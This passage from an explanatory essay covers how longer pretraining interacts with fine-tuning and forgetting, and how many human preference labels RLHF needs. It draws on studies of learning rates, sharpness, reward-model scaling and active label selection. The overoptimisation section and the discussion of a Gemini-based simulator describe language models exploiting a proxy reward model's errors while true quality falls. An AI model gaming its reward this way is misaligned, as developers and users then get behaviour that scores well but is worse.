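Springer and colleagues also tested the small models' fragility directly by adding random noise to their parameters and measuring how much worse they became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than its sensitivity to parameter changes grows, so extra pretraining still helps. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and a model with more pretraining ends up worse after its parameters are changed. This turning point comes earlier when the changes are larger.

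They explain this with a simplified network that learns patterns one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but it also gives noise one more thing to damage. If d is the width of the network and g is the size of the noise, learning the pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dg² − σ) × σ

Suppose 2dg² is 0.1. The formula gives −0.2 for a pattern of strength 0.5, which is a clear improvement. It gives +0.0025 for a pattern of strength 0.05, so the noisy network would perform better without that pattern. Long pretraining adds many such weak patterns.

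Fine-tuning changes the parameters in a more orderly way than noise does, but the pattern was similar. Developers can reduce the damage by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, but the model is then less able to learn the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six tasks, longer pretraining eventually made the model worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of them, and worse at the task itself on two.

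*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) adds some independent evidence. It describes how small disturbances early in fine-tuning can lead copies of the same model towards different solutions. Longer pretraining made small vision models less sensitive to these disturbances, but it could make language models more sensitive, including OLMo when fine-tuned on maths problems.

### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

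Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because smaller steps let the model settle at a lower loss. Springer and colleagues took their OLMo-1B copies from a single run, so the copies trained on more text also had a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the falling rate causes much of the harm.

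Their explanation depends on sharpness, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their current values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for what happens when fine-tuning moves them:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (sharpness in that direction)

Doubling the sharpness doubles the damage, and halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter. In simple forms of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that level, the steps are too large for the model to stay in such a sharp region. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore allows sharpness to grow tenfold. Nobody has proved that large language models follow this rule exactly, because developers train them with more complicated methods.

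The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, then lowered it at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that its sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as the model trained on more text. Once the rate began to fall, sharpness rose steeply, and so did the amount the model forgot when they fine-tuned it. If the amount of text alone caused the harm, forgetting should have grown during the constant phase too.

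They acknowledge that this evidence does not prove causation, and most of their models had between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their account also has to fit Springer and colleagues' small models, which were more sensitive when trained on more text, even though each came from a separate run that ended with a learning rate of zero. The final learning rate therefore can't explain the difference between those models. The length of the decay might, since a longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at low rates. Watts and colleagues found some support for this in 60-million-parameter models, all trained on 192 billion tokens. Lowering the rate over only the last 5 per cent of training gave the best results after fine-tuning, while lowering it over the last 20 per cent gave the best results before fine-tuning.

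In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) went further and left out the decay altogether. Their 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did better after fine-tuning than models trained with the usual decay, though the usual models could look better beforehand. Developers who choose a pretraining recipe by testing the pretrained model may therefore pick the one that gives the worse assistant.

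Watts and colleagues also tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Each step first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the change that would lower the loss from there, and applies that change to the original parameters. This trains the model to perform well across a range of nearby parameter values. Fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss of a standard 60-million-parameter model by 0.5, but that of a model trained this way by only 0.1. The advantage grew as pretraining got longer.

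This method roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, but developers can use it only at the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method for another 50 billion, little more than 1 per cent of the total. After fine-tuning on maths, the model forgot 31 per cent less than one trained with the standard recipe during that final stage.

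### A gentler start to fine-tuning

Developers can also reduce the harm in a model they have already pretrained. Fine-tuning normally replaces a broad mix of web text with a narrow set of instructions all at once. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, made the switch gradual by training on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on pretraining text) + α × (loss on instructions)

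The weight α starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first 16 to 128 training steps. They compared this gradual increase with an abrupt switch and with replay, which gives pretraining text half the weight throughout.

They used seven saved copies of OLMo-1B, with 1.4 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, and two sets of instruction data. With the abrupt switch, results got worse as pretraining got longer, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual switch, results held steady or improved, and the best result on one of the two datasets came from the copy with the most pretraining. Replay also helped. InstructGPT's developers had used a form of it for a similar reason, and Feng and colleagues' early exposure addresses the same problem during pretraining.

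The gradual switch needs the pretraining data, which many open-weight developers don't release, and more compute at the start. The language experiments also used only one model. But every method here reduced the damage without more human judgements, which weakens the case that longer pretraining requires more of them.

### Resisting new behaviour and forgetting old abilities

Elasticity and catastrophic overtraining are different failures. Elasticity means the model doesn't keep the behaviour that alignment taught it, while catastrophic overtraining means fine-tuning damages abilities the model already had, such as answering science questions. More examples of honest answers might help with elasticity. They would be unlikely to restore lost knowledge of science, and could make the loss worse if they led to more fine-tuning.

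The two lines of research even disagree about whether more pretraining makes a model's fit to its pretraining text more stable. In the elasticity theorem, the fit becomes more stable as the amount of text grows. Springer and colleagues measured the reverse in their small models, whose fit to web text became easier to disturb. Rofin and colleagues describe models with long pretraining as quicker to learn new things and quicker to forget old ones. That description also fits the TinyLlama results, if the copies with more pretraining dropped faster because they learned the negative reviews faster. Such a model might need fewer labels to learn a behaviour but lose it more easily in later training.

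The 3 per cent drop in instruction following that Springer and colleagues found is the most direct sign that longer pretraining can weaken alignment itself. The drop is small, and Patil and colleagues largely avoided it with the same number of examples. Both groups also made limited use of Anthropic's dataset. Patil and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred response in each comparison, and Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about reward models and RLHF, where developers use most preference labels.

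None of these researchers measured how many human labels would make up for longer pretraining. Ji and colleagues came closest, since they varied both the amount of pretraining and the number of positive reviews. But they combined the results for different numbers of reviews when they compared copies of TinyLlama, and film reviews are very different from human values. Patil and colleagues gave every copy the same 160,800 examples from Anthropic's dataset.

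### An experiment that would answer the question

A useful experiment would have to separate model size, total tokens and tokens per parameter. Six pretraining runs would be enough for a first attempt:

| Parameters | 200 tokens per parameter | 800 tokens per parameter | 3,200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| 4 billion | 0.8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 12.8 trillion |

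Within each column, the ratio stays constant while model size changes. Two of the token counts, 0.8 trillion and 3.2 trillion, appear in both rows, so models trained on the same amount of text can also be compared at different ratios. All six models should be dense, train on the same mix of text without repetition, and complete their own learning-rate decay. Saving a copy of each model just before the decay would show how much of any effect comes from the learning rate. By the 6ND formula, the six runs would take about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, three quarters of what DeepMind used to train Gopher and about 4 per cent of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took.

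The researchers would then align each model with 2,500, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 human comparisons, each set containing the smaller ones. They would need to tune the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model, because a rate that suits one may damage another. They should also run everything with and without replay. With three learning rates and three repetitions, that makes 432 runs, fewer than the 630 Patil and colleagues did. At the crowdworker price of $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, the largest set of labels would cost about $210,000 to $250,000.

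People would judge the finished models on new prompts, including some where the honest answer is unwelcome. They would judge them again after unrelated fine-tuning, to see whether the behaviour lasts, and standard tests would show what the models had forgotten. The result to report is n, the smallest number of labels with which a model reaches a standard of behaviour that the researchers set in advance. If T is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters, they could fit

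n = c × Tᵃ × Nᵇ

If a and b are both zero, the number of labels can stay the same regardless of pretraining. If a is 1, the number of labels has to grow in proportion to total tokens when b is 0, and to tokens per parameter when b is −1. If a is one half, training a model of the same size on thirty times as much text would require about five and a half times as many labels. A negative a would mean that longer pretraining reduces the number of labels needed.

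Using the same set of comparisons for every model keeps the test fair, but those comparisons would be between other models' responses, and Meta found with Llama 2 that reward models can lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses. A second version of the test should therefore collect new labels on each model's own responses, at least for the models at the two extremes of the table.

Researchers could start much more cheaply with existing models by repeating Patil and colleagues' experiment on the same seven copies of OLMo-1B with a quarter and a sixteenth of the examples. This would cover only one model size, a little more than a doubling of pretraining text, and learning by imitation. But if the copies with more pretraining needed clearly more examples to reach the same score, it would be the first direct evidence that models need more human feedback as pretraining increases.

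## What does an additional human label buy?

A developer who has too few labels loses little if the last half-million would barely change the result, even if longer pretraining does raise the number a model needs. Researchers who measure the value of extra labels often use a model as the labeller, because buying enough human judgements to compare many dataset sizes is expensive.

### Over-optimisation

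In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

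The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The gold score R then follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and optimised models. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the reward model's mistakes cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 and comes when the reward model chooses among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among 60,000 lowers the score to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

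More labels delay the decline in gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, extra comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, while using four times as many new ones helped substantially.

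Random error explains part of this. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the share of an apparent gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. More labels increase that share by reducing the noise. But under these assumptions the true quality would never fall, so something else must cause the decline, such as rare but very large errors.

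Developers can't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, Oh, Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train small models on labels from a weak AI judge. According to that judge, the trained models often won over 90 per cent of comparisons with their starting versions, yet some lost more than 10 points on standard tests.

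### Diminishing returns

Anthropic's 2022 work gives a rough estimate from real human labels. Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy of their reward models on helpfulness comparisons as

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. Every tenfold increase in comparisons adds the same amount, which is 3.5 percentage points if the logarithm is natural and 1.5 if it is to base 10. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 80,000 takes 72,000 new labels, and the next equal gain takes 720,000. The pattern was less regular on a dataset of summaries, where accuracy changed sharply between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

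In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement-learning step, which uses no new labels. Results in maths and programming improved quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The paper is sometimes cited as showing that much more preference data brings only small gains, but these results concern prompts, not preference data. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent made the trained model worse, which suggests that good prompts are scarce.

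The reward model itself did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. In one test they used 11,000 maths questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In another they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste, but it suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should ask people about many different prompts.

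Larger language models also gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter language model to 1.9 per cent for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues saw the same tendency in smaller models. Neither group varied the length of pretraining.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an explanation for the diminishing returns. Suppose that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The most a developer can do is find the best of those 2M, and the best of m random draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, and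 the model may move a divergence of at most K from its starting point, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Moving the model further when there are few labels achieves nothing and risks over-optimisation, and extra labels have no effect when K is small. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Thirty times as many would raise the limit set by labels by 11 per cent if every response suited every prompt, and by 20 per cent if one in a thousand did.

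To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best score reached, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two slow forms of growth. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. They did not train any language models against these reward models, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

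All these curves describe average quality or accuracy. A few labels that reveal a rare and dangerous failure could be far more valuable than the average suggests.

### Steady gains from more data

Some skills do keep improving with more preference data. For *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group made 15 million pairs from answers on the Stack Exchange forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to predict the votes, then tested them on three kinds of comparison:

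| Test | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | steady improvement at every model size |
| Recognising correct answers in maths, code and science | steady improvement in the largest model, little or none in the smallest |
| Predicting which response people or GPT-4 preferred | no steady improvement at any size |

Length explains part of the last result. At first the models relied heavily on length, rating longer answers as better, but they did this less as training went on. Some of the judges whose choices they had to predict still favoured long answers. But even after correcting for length and formatting, more training did not bring steady gains, so the forum voters and the judges probably differed in other ways too. More data on one group's preferences does not necessarily help predict another's.

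Votes also reduced the need for new labels. The researchers trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three existing preference datasets, with and without prior training on forum votes, and measured how well they predicted real users' choices:

| Preference pairs | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

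With forum votes, 7,000 pairs gave a better result than 100,000 without them. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table can't show exactly how many pairs the votes replace. But a large increase in pairs may add little, since even the 800,000 pairs gained only 3.3 points over the 7,000.

The source of the votes also mattered. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on a common reward-model benchmark, compared with 77.0 for the same number of pairs from Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

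Correcting bad labels can also be worth more than collecting additional ones. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs had not improved the results. Liu and colleagues also had 14 million pairs that their final filtering had discarded, many of which seemed to be labelled the wrong way round. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses and added the pairs to the training data, the best reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

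### Choosing the questions

To derive their limit, Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose all the pairs in advance and cannot predict the quality of one response from that of another. In practice, a reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones, and developers can look at the first labels before deciding which pairs to have labelled next. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to exploit both.

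They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths, and collected one choice between two responses for each prompt. They compared four procedures:

- **Offline RLHF** collects all the choices on the starting model's responses, then trains the reward model, then the language model.
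- **Periodic RLHF** stops after every 25,600 choices, retrains both models and collects the next choices on the new model's responses.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every batch of 64 choices.
- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF but selects the pairs from which a label should teach the most.

To select those pairs, the algorithm needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. Asghari and colleagues estimated this by adding 100 small networks, called heads, that each produce a score. Every head has a fixed random part and a part that learns from the labels. Training makes the heads' scores similar on responses like those already labelled, while the random parts keep the scores different on unfamiliar ones.

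For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that the labeller will choose the first response in a pair, and the algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across heads.

Choosing the pairs with the highest variance is different from choosing those with an average prediction near 50 per cent. If all 100 heads predict 50 per cent, the variance is zero. The heads agree that the responses are equally good, so a label would add little information. If half predict 20 per cent and half predict 80 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent but the variance is 0.09, and a label gives evidence about which half is wrong. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive"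 and "Neutral."

The other important change prevents a collapse. During training, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of a response Y, compared with another response Y′, in proportion to

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Without the last term, ε, the signals for the two responses cancel out. If the reward model gives Y a 60 per cent chance, Y gets +0.1 and Y′ gets −0.1. The researchers add a small positive ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals so that encouragement outweighs discouragement. If ε were 0.02, the signals would be +0.12 and −0.08. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier copy of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results. Hou and colleagues had similarly dealt with unstable training by shrinking negative rewards, because these can make a model behave unpredictably.

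Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs also clearly beat the offline method, so some of the reduction in choices comes from updating the models often.

### How far to trust the tenfold saving

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated all of these choices. The same simulator judged the final models, so a language model that learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve. The simulator also applies a single set of preferences to every prompt, whereas human annotators get tired and differ in their preferences.

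Many developers would also save less than the comparison with offline RLHF suggests. Anthropic and Meta were already collecting labels in rounds on their latest models in 2022 and 2023, much like periodic RLHF. Developers who do this have already made part of the saving.

Waiting for people to answer need not be a major obstacle. If 64 annotators work at the same time and take five minutes per comparison, they can produce 20,000 labels in about 26 hours of labelling.

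Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate against the starting model, after n choices, as

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each method. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends one curve to five times that number and the other to 5,000 times. The ratio is also a fragile measure. If offline RLHF levelled off just below the win rate that exploration reached, no number of labels would be enough to match it, and the saving would be infinite even though the two models were almost equally good.

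Oh and colleagues got a different result when they compared random pairs with actively selected ones, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and labels from AI judges. Active selection brought no consistent improvement and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on one judge's labels, its scores on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with huge differences between runs, but didn't fall with active selection.

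Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 open models and used a set of small networks to predict each response's quality and estimate how uncertain each prediction was. Their best methods chose pairs in which one response could plausibly be much better than the other, and a language model again supplied the labels. Models trained on these pairs did as well as or better than models trained on pairs chosen by fixed rules, with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

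The three groups selected pairs in different ways. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which the heads disagreed, and Melikidze and colleagues for pairs whose responses might differ greatly in quality. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs on which the model already had a strong preference. They used no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues found that methods without one could not compete with their own. The negative result therefore doesn't refute the tenfold saving, but it shows that developers can't count on such a saving from every selection method.

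### The same label can help one model and harm another

Selection can also help after the labels have been collected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much each pair helps a particular model. The gradient of the loss shows how training on some data would change the model's parameters. They multiplied two gradients together:

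influence of a pair ≈ (gradient on validation data) · (gradient on the pair)

A pair's influence is high when learning from it would also improve the model's predictions on the validation data, a separate set of comparisons. Researchers divided 5,000 pairs into three groups by influence and trained two small models on each group. The middle group worked best. Pairs with low influence made the models worse at predicting new comparisons, and pairs with high influence led them to overfit.

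The value of a pair depends on the model's current parameters, because gradients do. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair which helps one model may harm another. Calculating the influence of all 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, so they developed an approximation that took five minutes. Models trained on the 50 to 64 per cent of pairs selected by the approximation had an average win rate 13.58 per cent higher than models trained on all the pairs.

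Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose a simpler score for a pair of responses Y and Y′:

potential = |r(Y) − r(Y′)| − |r̂(Y) − r̂(Y′)|

A pair's potential is the gap between its two responses according to a reward model, minus the gap that the language model's own probabilities already imply. A pair with gaps of 6 and 1 has a potential of 5, so the model still has a lot to learn from it. Once training has widened the implied gap to 5.5, the potential is only 0.5. Training on the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest potential gave better results than training on 40 per cent chosen at random or by either gap alone.

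This limits the reuse of old labels. An old comparison is still a true record of what someone preferred, but a newer model may already have learned what it teaches. A developer with ten million stored labels may therefore have far fewer that are useful for the next model. Both studies trained language models directly on the pairs, but old labels may stay more useful for training reward models, as Meta's practice with Llama 3 suggests.

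Discarding half of a labelled dataset saves computing but no human work, because people have already judged every pair. To save labels, a developer has to choose which pairs to use before people judge them. Huang and colleagues' score allows this because it uses only the sizes of the two gaps, not which response a person would prefer. But it requires a reward model good enough to estimate the first gap.

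### Tenfold and thirty-fold

If the number of labels a model needs were proportional to its training tokens per active parameter, the thirty-fold rise in that ratio and the tenfold saving in labels would mean that developers now need three times as many labels as in 2022. Nobody has shown that the two are proportional. The table gives the result under other assumptions, compared with the number needed before the rise.

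| If the labels needed | After a thirty-fold rise | With a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| do not depend on the ratio | the same number | one tenth |
| grow with its square root | 5.5 times as many | about half |
| grow in proportion to it | 30 times as many | 3 times as many |

The thirty-fold rise and the tenfold saving also come from very different measurements. The rise is a trend across many models, while Asghari and colleagues measured the saving on one model whose pretraining never changed. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a model trained on more text would need more labels or save as many. The saving is also for one level of performance, and a developer who wants a higher standard of behaviour may need more labels regardless of pretraining.

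Even on the least favourable assumption in the table, better collection would offset a good part of the rise. If the need for labels grew 3.1-fold a year along with the ratio, a tenfold reduction in the labels required would offset about two years of growth. This would be a one-time gain unless the reduction grew with the number of labels, as Asghari and colleagues project but have not yet tested.
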